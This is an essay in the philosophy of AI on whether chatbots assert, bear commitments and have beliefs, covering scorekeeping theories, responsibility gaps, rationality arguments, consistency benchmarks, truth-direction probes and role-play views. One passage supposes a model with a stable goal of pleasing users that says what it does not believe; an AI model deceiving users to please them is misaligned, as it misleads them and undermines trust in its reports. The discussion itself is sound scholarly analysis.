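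As Williams and Bayne explain, Butlin and Viebahn think that sanctions work only if other speakers keep track of how credible the asserter is, the asserter is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the asserter. People do keep track of which chatbots are reliable, and training on human feedback may make a chatbot sensitive to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is good or bad for a chatbot. To show why this matters, they describe a thermometer with a button that people press when it gives a wrong reading. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to the presses, but it seems wrong to say that anyone has sanctioned it. Sambrotta similarly argues that we can't hold today's machines responsible because they can't appreciate a punishment as a punishment.

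This requirement may seem too strong even for people. A dying man who no longer needs anyone's trust can still tell his family where he put his will. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that it would be bad for him if his family didn't believe him, since he wants them to find it. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system with interests would probably have to be conscious or care about something. That ties assertion to sentience, or to something close to it, whereas Brandom kept sapience and sentience apart.

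Losing an entitlement can't by itself distinguish speakers from instruments, even though it doesn't seem to require interests. Under Brandom's internal sanctions, for example, people can lose the right to attend a festival they never wanted to attend. Similarly, after a chatbot has recommended several wrong doses, a hospital could bar nurses from acting on its advice without asking a doctor. The chatbot would then have lost an entitlement. But the hospital could also stop nurses from relying on a faulty thermometer, and that wouldn't make the thermometer a speaker. To distinguish the two, we need to add something else, such as the ability to dispute the loss or to win the entitlement back by giving better reasons.

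### One answer under pressure

Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried keeping score on an actual chatbot. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for 150 to 200 words on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad read the answer as committing Claude to four claims: that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies, that AI companions give some isolated people "genuine comfort", that they also carry risks such as dependency, and that governments should regulate them because a ban would be disproportionate.

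Muhammad then challenged this answer by telling Claude to reconsider it in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude agreed that these were serious concerns but said they only strengthened the case for regulation, and pointed out that we regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies manipulate lonely people, those people choose less freely than the original answer assumed, and that Claude did not revise this assumption.

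In the last prompt, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies show that AI companions significantly increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude replied that this would create "significant tension" with its earlier claims and that prohibition would become "more defensible" if the products worked like addictive substances. But it used only conditionals such as "if the data showed", and it never said that its claim about genuine comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a rational speaker would revise the claim but did not itself take responsibility for revising it.

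Claude's answer is easier to defend than this suggests. A companion may give someone real comfort tonight and leave them lonelier after a year, as alcohol can, so Claude did not clearly have to withdraw the claim. Answering a stipulation in conditionals is also reasonable, because supposing that studies have found something is different from learning that they have. Muhammad reports one conversation with one model, on a single question about which reasonable people disagree, and no human comparison. The test illustrates a method, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how chatbots in general respond to challenges.

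Muhammad grants that the test is narrow and that many people would hedge in the same way. But Muhammad says others can later remind a person of what she said and hold her to it, whereas Claude is not accountable for any lasting score.

### Which entity would be bound

That difference concerns what happens after the conversation, so no improvement in Claude's wording would remove it. To decide whether a chatbot undertakes commitments, we have to ask four questions, which may have different answers: whether it keeps track of what it has said, whether anyone holds it to what it said, whether anything they do to it could be a sanction, and whether something lasts long enough to bear the commitment.

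In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton thinks that language models are responsive to norms but do not own them. They are responsive in that if a model writes that Paris is the capital of France, people can infer that Lyon isn't, and the model will adjust its answers when someone corrects it. To own norms, a speaker must also treat its claims as commitments for which others can hold it accountable.

It is also unclear what would own the commitment. A chatbot typically keeps track of its claims because the software resends the earlier conversation to the model with each new message. If a user edited that record so that the chatbot seemed to have recommended a poisonous mushroom, the model might well produce an apology for a recommendation it never made. The same weights may also be running in thousands of other conversations, and may be producing different advice about the same mushroom for other people.

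| Possible bearer | In its favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The single conversation | It contains both the claims and the challenges to them. | It ends when the user stops writing, so nobody can call it to account afterwards. |
| The trained model | It may last for years, and its developers can correct it. | It can give incompatible answers to different users at once, and its weights keep no record of them. |
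| The named assistant, such as Claude | Users address it by name, and stored notes may connect their conversations. | The developer can put a new model behind the name, and the new model never made the old claims. |
| The company | It lasts, keeps records and can pay compensation. | Usually nobody there has seen or approved the particular claim. |

When a person breaks a commitment, the same individual normally takes the blame, corrects the behavior, and bears any legal liability. If Joe promises to drive Ana to the airport and forgets, she can remind him, and he is bound because he made the promise. With a chatbot, these roles can fall to different parties. If it makes a false claim, users blame the named assistant, the developers retrain the model, and a court would most likely hold the company liable.

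Memory that lasts between conversations would help with some of this, since a chatbot could look up what it told a user last week. Replacing the model need not end a commitment either. A new finance minister is responsible for repaying what the previous one borrowed, because the debts belong to the office and there are rules for handing it on. People could make similar rules for a named assistant, requiring each new model to stand by its predecessor's claims or publicly withdraw them. But these rules would decide only which entity people should hold to its word, and would not guarantee that it understood what it had said.

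### Whether people could make chatbots responsible

In 2004 Andreas Matthias described "responsibility gaps", cases in which a machine that learns does damage and nobody could have predicted or controlled what it did. One of his examples was a lift that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, so he misses a meeting. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that chatbots create a special gap of this kind, because claims and promises create obligations to particular people. If Ana promises to mow Joe's lawn and doesn't, Joe in particular has a complaint against her.

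Löhr imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, that slowly learns its owner's habits. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology, since Alexa only passed on the order. But suppose the owner tells Alexa to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon can say that the device isn't defective and is still learning, so no human seems answerable to the owner. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak, in which case we have no words for what they do, or, as he prefers, we should broaden our notion of responsibility to include them.

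A law could instead make Amazon liable whenever its device accepts an instruction and fails to carry it out, even if the device still has much to learn. We also have words for things that inform us without being responsible, as when we say that a clock "says" it is noon or a sign "says" a shop is open. Löhr's best point is that compensation from Amazon wouldn't give the owner everything a speaker owes. The owner may also want an explanation of why the oven stayed cold, which Amazon may be unable to give.

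On Brandom's theory, chatbots would not become thinkers just because people started to treat them as responsible. Brandom requires mutual recognition, so a chatbot would also have to hold people to what they say. A chatbot can point out that a user's new plan exceeds the budget the user set earlier, but if it drops the point as soon as the user gets annoyed, it isn't holding the user to anything. It would have to keep objecting until the user gave a good answer, and then stop.

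Companies already have legal responsibilities and can owe money, break contracts and sue, but they do all this through employees who understand the contracts. If a law made a chatbot liable for its statements, gave it a fund for paying damages and appointed lawyers to argue on its behalf, it would be responsible much as a company is, but all the understanding might still belong to the lawyers. The chatbot would come closer to what Brandom means by a thinker if it itself noticed when a new fact undermined something it had said, warned the people who had relied on that statement, and contested unfounded complaints.

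## Whether language models are rational and representational enough to have beliefs

Researchers can test whether a chatbot detects that a new fact undermines one of its earlier statements, even if they can't agree on whether it has an obligation to retract that statement. They can also look inside the model for states that represent the world and affect its output. Most theories of belief require this sensitivity to evidence, such representations, or both.

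### An argument that ChatGPT doesn't think

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue from rationality to the conclusion that ChatGPT has no thoughts at all:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are by nature rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The premises are consistent because both can be true if ChatGPT doesn't think. We can prove that there is no largest whole number in the same way, by showing that such a number would have to be larger than itself.

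According to Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager's *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), Stoljar and Zhang count a thinker as rational if most of its inferences are correct, meaning that the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with. Stoljar and Zhang accept that people have biases. But they say that if an individual's evidence never gave any support to its conclusions, we should decide that it isn't a thinker rather than that it is an extremely irrational one. Davidson required believers to be mostly rational for similar reasons.

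According to Gottlieb and colleagues, the second premise depends on what ChatGPT's evidence would be about, not on how many mistakes it makes. If ChatGPT had any evidence, it would be about which tokens tend to follow which. Facts about tokens don't support "Vienna is the capital of Austria", which is about a city. If ChatGPT inferred this sentence from them, it would be confusing words with things, like someone who inferred from the six letters in "Vienna" that the city has six districts. If its conclusions were about tokens too, its inferences might be correct, but it would be thinking only about tokens.

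Even a model that answered every question correctly would satisfy the second premise, so progress since 2024 doesn't refute it. The premise is still doubtful, because words can be evidence about the world. A historian who knows the Congress of Vienna only from documents also starts from words on paper, and those words support conclusions about 1815 because the documents are mostly reliable. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that the historian knows what the words mean and ChatGPT doesn't. But then their argument relies mostly on the claim that nothing in ChatGPT is about the world, which is a claim about intentionality rather than rationality.

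### Right once and right every time

A critic could instead defend the second premise by arguing that chatbots are too inconsistent to count as rational. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best recent evidence in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that test the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

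The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used the repeated answers to estimate how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if asked each of the four questions in a family four times. The five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Sixteen correct answers in a row is a strict standard. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would meet it only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. We don't know how often people would meet the standard, because individual human raters, who got 90.8% of the original questions right, answered each question only once. The selection of questions also favoured people, because an original question was included only if at least one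 earlier model had got it wrong and at least three of four people had got it right.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception, such as miscounting overlapping keys. These are not errors of reasoning. If Ana miscounts the keys on a ring, we conclude that she didn't look carefully, not that she is irrational. On the families that tested arithmetic and rule-following, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% even by the severe standard.

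About 8% of the wrong answers are more worrying. In these, the model overlooked a changed detail and answered a familiar version of the question, or accepted a false assumption. Grzankowski and colleagues had discussed similar failures in earlier models. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon can't operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. But people make mistakes like this too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although it was Noah who took them.

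Grzankowski and colleagues use such cases to criticise what they call the robustness strategy, which infers from a model's failures that it lacked the relevant ability even when it succeeded. A tutor may reasonably decide that a student never understood arithmetic if the student does well only on that tutor's own tests. But failure doesn't always show a lack of competence. A tired person can get a sum wrong, and early chatbots miscounted the letters in "strawberry" partly because they received the word in chunks rather than letter by letter.

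The pattern of a model's errors can help distinguish a missing skill from a slip. If a model lacked the skill that a family of questions tests, failing one question should make it much more likely to fail the others. Kelly and colleagues found only a weak tendency of this kind. When one of the twelve best models made any error in a family, it usually got just one of the four questions wrong. This looks more like slips than missing skills. However, different models often slipped on the same question, so some feature of that question must have misled them.

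The results therefore give little support to a critic who says current models are too irrational to think. But the results cover only short questions with settled answers, and a model that does well on these might still keep asserting a refuted claim in a long conversation. They are also relevant only to views such as Davidson's, which require thinkers to reason well. Zangwill's view depends on whether the norms of rationality apply to a system, which a high score can't establish.

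Some comparisons between models and people do not test rationality. *CogGym* (2026) gives models published psychology experiments and compares their judgements with those of the original participants. New human participants agreed with the original ones at an R² of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62. The models' answers were more confident and less varied than people's. But people are often irrational, so a model that differs from them may be reasoning worse or better. The difference also doesn't show whether the model's states are about anything.

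### Whether bad reasoning is still thinking

Gottlieb and colleagues deny the other premise, that thinkers must be rational. They argue that an incorrect inference is still an inference, and that to infer is to think. A teacher who finds a mistake in a student's reasoning doesn't conclude that the student wasn't reasoning. The point also holds on several rival theories of inference. In Cameron Buckner's theory, for example, animals infer by judging that a new situation resembles familiar ones. A lioness who has learnt that giraffes are safe to attack when they are stuck in sand may wrongly infer that it is safe to attack one where the sand is too shallow to trap it, and get kicked.

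Stoljar and Zhang already accept that thinkers make mistakes, but they are concerned with something whose inferences are *all* incorrect. A teacher who found that no line of a student's work followed from another might well suspect that the student was just copying symbols. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that a mind might have a bad rule built in and follow it every time. This possibility matters for language models only if all their evidence is about words, because otherwise they get most easy inferences right.

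Gottlieb and colleagues also suggest that if models think, they probably do so purely by association. Someone who was sick after eating fish may feel ill at the smell of it for years, even after learning that the fish wasn't to blame. Reasons don't break the association, but smelling fish many times without being sick (extinction) or pairing the smell with something pleasant (counterconditioning) may. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a step from one thought to another is probably associative if these are the only ways to change it directly.

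They then compare training a model on more text to extinction. If a model has learnt to write "furiously" after "sleep", it will lose the habit after processing many texts in which other words follow "sleep". Training on human ratings resembles counterconditioning, since low scores discourage an answer. Developers can also raise a model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, but this affects everything it writes and doesn't target any particular step.

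That leaves conversation, where a chatbot seems to respond to a reason if it changes its answer when a user gives it a good reason to. Gottlieb and colleagues disagree. They say that one has to believe a reason to act for it. A model's beliefs would be stored in its weights, which a conversation doesn't change.

This is the weakest step in their argument, because they count passing judgements as thoughts, as well as lasting beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), suggest that a model's passing beliefs would be in its activations, the temporary patterns of activity that a prompt produces, and these change during a conversation. A person with severe amnesia may form no lasting memories but still follow an argument, and even change their mind, for as long as they can remember it. Models also learn from examples within a prompt. For instance, if 1 goes with 3,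 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like associative learning.

If language models have purely associative minds, they would have one proposed mark of the mental, intentionality, without the other, normativity. A thought of fish is about fish even if a smell, rather than reasoning, brought it to mind. But a purely associative mind would make no inferences, so nobody could criticise it for reasoning badly.

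### Credences that guarantee a loss

Rationality also applies to how strongly someone believes something. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.80 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.35 that it won't. She should then consider €0.80 a fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if it rains, and €0.35 for one that pays €1 if it doesn't.

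If Ana buys both tickets, she spends €1.15. Exactly one of them will pay out, so she gets €1 back and loses €0.15 whatever the weather. With credences of 0.80 and 0.20, she would spend €1 and break even. With credences of 0.80 and 0.10, she would be willing to sell both tickets for €0.90 and would then have to pay out €1. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if her credences add up to exactly 1. Ana is incoherent even if she never bets, and the bets only make this obvious.

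A chatbot might put the chance of rain at 80% in one answer and the chance of no rain at 35% in another. Those figures add up to more than 100%, but they might only be the sort of numbers that people write in such sentences, rather than the chatbot's credences. We can find out a person's credences by offering bets for money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that we can't pay a language model and have no reason to think it would care about money if we could. They propose looking for its beliefs in its internal states instead.

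### States that represent the world

This proposal makes sense only if a model's internal states represent something. Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions for representation from the main theories of it. The states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five to some extent, and that they meet the last because training gives their internal states functions.

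Othello-GPT, the network that learnt to track the board from lists of moves, illustrates several of the conditions. Probes that read the state of each square from the network's activity were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when researchers left all the games that began with one of them out of the training, the network did just as well on those games as on the others, so it had not simply memorised its examples.

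A 2022 experiment tested whether GPT-3, an early text-only model, had learnt how directions are related to one another. The researchers showed the model grids of zeros containing a single 1 and told it where the 1 was. After seeing only examples labelled with northerly and easterly directions, GPT-3 could correctly label a 1 in the south or west. It could still do this when the researchers had rotated the whole grid, so it can't just have been repeating familiar descriptions of grids. It had evidently learnt these relations from text.

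Researchers can now also follow the steps a model takes to reach an answer. In 2025 a team at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a publicly deployed model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, it answered "Sacramento". The team also found that the model used the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese. This bears on the worry that a state activated by "horse" is only about the word, because a feature shared by three languages doesn't depend on any one word.

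These experiments are evidence of intentionality, at least on theories that don't require a subject with a point of view. They are less clearly evidence of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to some degree, though they think language models meet them to a much greater degree. A system can also represent Texas without taking any claim about Texas to be true.

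### Four standards for a belief-like state

Researchers look for something closer to belief by showing a model true and false sentences and training a probe to identify, from the model's activity, which kind it was shown. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. They propose four standards for deciding whether such a probe has found a belief-like state. The examples of failure here are invented.

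| Standard | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model ought to know. | It marks most true statements about capital cities as false. |
| Coherence | The state is consistent across negations, combinations and rephrasings. | It marks both "Vienna is in Austria" and "Vienna is not in Austria" as true. |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for every subject. | The activity that marks truths about cities marks falsehoods about numbers. |
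| Use | The model relies on the state in producing its answers. | Altering the state makes no difference to what the model writes. |

Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough by itself to show that a language model has beliefs. To test accuracy, researchers need sentences whose truth nobody disputes, but such sentences are usually also easy to check online and widely believed in the West. A probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting one of those properties instead. Coherence is easier to test because nobody has to know the answers. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent believer will not accept both. However, coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a novel can be coherent even though most of its sentences are false.

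Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a model can meet their standards to different degrees, and they chose the standards partly because researchers can apply them. Accuracy, uniformity and use mainly concern whether a state represents the world and guides what the model does. Coherence concerns rationality, but only in the sense of conforming to rational norms. If a model's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.15, we can call them incoherent without settling whether the model *ought* to correct them.

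### The search for a truth direction

We can picture a model's activity at any moment as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers hope to find a direction in this space that separates true sentences from false ones. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that did this with high accuracy, but their test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy fell even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had detected a feature that happened to correlate with truth in the original sentences.

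Other early experiments altered a model's internal activity to test whether the model uses the information found there. Also in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues found directions connected with truthful answers in a small model called Alpaca, and shifted its activity along them as it wrote. Its truthfulness score on a test about common misconceptions rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark shifted activity similarly and got models to treat false statements as true. These experiments show that the directions affect what a model writes. But a shift towards "truth" may also be a shift towards caution or the style of careful writers, and either could raise the score.

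Later methods avoid some of the problems with probes. A probe finds only what researchers have trained it to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders break a model's activity into thousands of recurring features without researchers specifying them in advance. A newer method is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in English about another model's activity. A researcher could ask an oracle whether the other model takes a sentence to be true, but would have to check that the answer didn't just reflect what the *oracle* had learnt about the sentence.

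Goldstein and Levinstein wrote in 2026 that they had no full answer to whether language models tag sentences as true or false and use the tags in deciding what to write. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also cites a finding that the directions in a model's activations that represent factuality "can change dramatically over a conversation", so a claim represented as factual at the beginning may no longer be by the end.

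People also change their minds during conversations, so a change in a chatbot's internal state is not in itself evidence against belief. The reason for the change matters. If the state changes because a user has proved that a bridge has closed, this looks like a belief responding to evidence. If it changes because the user has asked the chatbot to play a conspiracy theorist, the new state may only represent what is true in the story.

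### From representing to acting

Beliefs also guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's view that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true, as Ana does when she takes her umbrella. They therefore ask whether language models have stable dispositions to act, and think the evidence is inconclusive.

A person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires, so it doesn't matter much that most models act only by producing text. The best evidence that language models have beliefs comes from coding agents, which are language models that can use a computer to write software. They divide a task into steps, write code, run tests, and change their plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants the program to work and believes that the error is in a certain file.

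Goldstein and Levinstein list several difficulties. Users set the agent's goals, but employees often get their goals at work from a manager and still have them. Agents may begin each session with no memory of earlier ones, but a person with amnesia still has beliefs. The most serious difficulty is that a small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see its behaviour as the pursuit of a single goal.

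One reply is that each conversation involves a different agent, with its own beliefs and desires. An agent playing chess wants to win, but the one writing a poem tomorrow has no interest in chess. Another reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe to achieve it. But almost any answer could be an attempt to please. To test this second reply, we would need to find out what the model believed independently of what it said, which would again mean looking for belief-like states inside it.

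In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) deliberately adopts the theory most likely to credit models with mental states. He still concludes that they have only a limited range of such states and perform only one type of intentional action.

Some theories are stricter about the role a belief has to play. Psychofunctionalists define belief by the role scientific psychology discovers for it in humans. As *AI Wellbeing* points out, they may deny that language agents have beliefs because the agents work so differently inside. Grzankowski and colleagues describe the general problem of deciding which features of human belief are essential to belief. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If this discomfort is part of what belief is, a system without it has no beliefs, however well it reasons, but if it is just a feature of human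 believers, a system could lack it and still have beliefs.

### Stances and quasi-beliefs

Dennett thought we could attribute beliefs to a system without first finding them inside it. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, as when we predict that a dropped alarm clock will fall. From the design stance, we assume the clock will work as designed, and predict that it will ring at seven if we set it for seven. From the intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. This is the only practical way to play against a chess computer. We expect it to avoid losing its queen because we treat it as wanting to win and seeing the threat.

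Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail in this way really has beliefs. He denied that this made belief a matter of opinion. Someone who could calculate the movement of every particle in Ana's body, but had no concept of belief, would miss the pattern that connects her looking at the sky, taking an umbrella and telling Joe to take his.

Dennett's intentional stance combines the two marks, because we assign content to a system's states by assuming that the system is mostly rational. Consistency tests therefore matter to Dennett in a way they don't to Zangwill. We can predict most of a chatbot's answers by assuming that it knows the facts and wants to help. When it miscounts the keys in a picture, the prediction fails, and we do better to adopt the design stance and ask how it processes images.

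David Chalmers has proposed a weaker notion, the *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that it believes something, and he defines quasi-desires similarly. Dennett would call these states beliefs, but Chalmers leaves open whether they are. People who disagree about Dennett's theory can therefore agree that a chatbot has the quasi-belief that Vienna is the capital of Austria. They can still disagree about whether the state is really about Vienna and whether the chatbot is subject to any norms.

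Grzankowski and colleagues go a little further and argue that our everyday practice of attributing beliefs to people and animals gives us some reason to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to chatbots too, though other considerations could defeat that reason. They don't extend this argument to conscious experience, because chatbots learn from many human descriptions of experience, and that is probably enough to explain why they produce such descriptions.

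Sceptics often say that a chatbot's behaviour needs no mental explanation because the chatbot only predicts the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that the mental and predictive explanations may not compete. A neuroscientist could explain how Ana's arm reached for an umbrella without mentioning her beliefs, and Ana would still have reached for it because she believed it was raining. The predictive explanation is also uninformative, since it applies equally to right and wrong answers. But if a chatbot can keep track of what one character in a story knows and another doesn't, we can expect it to succeed on new stories of that kind. This is a good reply to quick dismissals, though it shows only that talk of a chatbot's beliefs can be useful and compatible with how the chatbot works, not that it is true.

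### Playing a character

Henry Shevlin, who co-wrote that paper, has distinguished three frameworks for thinking about AI minds. In the first, chatbots are mindless machines, and talk of their beliefs is at best a convenient metaphor. In the second, they are mere role-players, so their apparent beliefs belong to a character, as Hamlet's suspicions belong to Hamlet and not to the actor. In the third, they are minimal cognitive agents, which literally have some simple beliefs and desires but lack much of what human minds have.

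The role-playing view, which owes much to the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, explains well why a chatbot's character is unstable. A chatbot can be a cheerful tutor in one conversation and a gloomy detective in the next because it can play both roles. But role-playing can't explain everything a chatbot does. An actor playing a surgeon can't remove an appendix, but a chatbot playing a programmer writes programs that work. Something in the system must keep track of how the programs behave, whichever character the chatbot is playing.

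We could test whether a chatbot has beliefs of its own, separate from those of a character it plays, by asking it to play someone who thinks the earth is flat. A human actor in that role would say the earth is flat while still believing it is round. If the chatbot had an internal state that still marked "The earth is round" as true, and that state still affected how it planned a real voyage for the user, we would have some reason to distinguish its own belief from the character's. If every such state changed with the role, we would have found the character's beliefs but no separate beliefs held by the chatbot.
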